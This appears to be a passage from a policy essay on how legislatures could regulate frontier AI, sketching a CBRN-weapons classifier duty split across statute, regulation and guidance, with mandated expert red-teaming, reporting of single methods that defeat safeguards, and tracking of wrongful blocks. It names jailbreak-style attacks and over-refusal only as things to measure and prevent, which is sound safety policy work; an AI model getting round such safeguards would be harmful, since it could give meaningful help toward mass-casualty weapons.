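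Expiry dates suit technical details better than whole laws. If an entire statute expires, so do the duties in it that should last, and opponents can end them just by blocking renewal. However, the EU narrowly avoided its August deadline, which suggests that legislators can act quickly when they face a fixed date.

Scheduled review is easier to pass because it only requires someone to look at the law again, but that also means it may change nothing. Fixed intervals can also be too long if models improve faster than expected, as they did at hacking in early 2026. A legislature could instead require a review after a particular event, such as two developers' models completing a test that the agency relies on.

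### One classifier duty at three levels

The EU already spreads one set of duties across several texts. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act's transparency obligations apply from August 2, 2026, the Commission has published guidelines on them, and a voluntary code covers the marking of AI-generated content. A legislature could similarly divide a duty to filter requests for help with weapons. The wording below is a sketch and doesn't come from any existing bill.

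The statute would contain the duty itself:

> A developer that offers access to a frontier model must take effective measures, reflecting the state of the art, to prevent the model from giving meaningful help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must screen exchanges for such help or use another method that it can show is at least as effective. It must test the method before release and after any change that could weaken it, and must correct serious weaknesses without undue delay.

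A regulation would say how the developer must show that the measures work:

> Before releasing a new model generation, the developer shall have independent experts attack its safeguards. It shall report to the agency how much effort the experts made, any single method that defeated the safeguards on many questions, and the share of harmless exchanges that the safeguards blocked. If the developer learns of such a method after release, it shall block the method or restrict access to the model within 14 days. This regulation expires after 18 months unless the agency renews it.

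Guidance would describe current good practice:

> As of January 2027, a suitable filter evaluates each answer together with the request. A developer that uses a linear probe should refit it for every newly trained model and recheck the cutoff score. Testing should normally include at least 1,700 hours of attacks by experts. Until July 2027, the agency will presume that a developer following this guidance meets the screening duty.

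If a similar set of texts had existed in 2025, Anthropic's switch to a new filter design in January 2026 would have affected only the guidance. The regulation would still have applied because it covers how well any filter resists attack and how often it blocks harmless exchanges. Reporting wrongful blocks matters because a developer could otherwise satisfy the regulation by refusing all questions about biology.

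Of these numbers, the 1,700 hours, roughly the time testers spent on Anthropic's 2026 filter, would probably go out of date first. The agency might replace it with an estimate of what a successful attack would cost. The 14-day limit depends mainly on how fast engineers can work, though it might become too long if attackers automated their search for weaknesses.

The phrase "meaningful help" would cause more disputes than any of the numbers. A model that explains a routine laboratory method may help a novice a lot and a trained biologist very little, so the agency would have to decide which user it meant. It could specify this in the regulation and revise it as evidence from trials and evaluations improved.

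The statute also has a gap for open models. It applies only to developers that offer access to a model, because a developer can't screen exchanges on other people's computers. A company could avoid the duty by publishing the model's weights for others to run. If the statute covered published weights too, developers of the most capable open models might have to remove dangerous knowledge before release or not publish the weights at all. The legislature should decide whether to cover them, because guidance on filters can't settle whether companies may publish such models.
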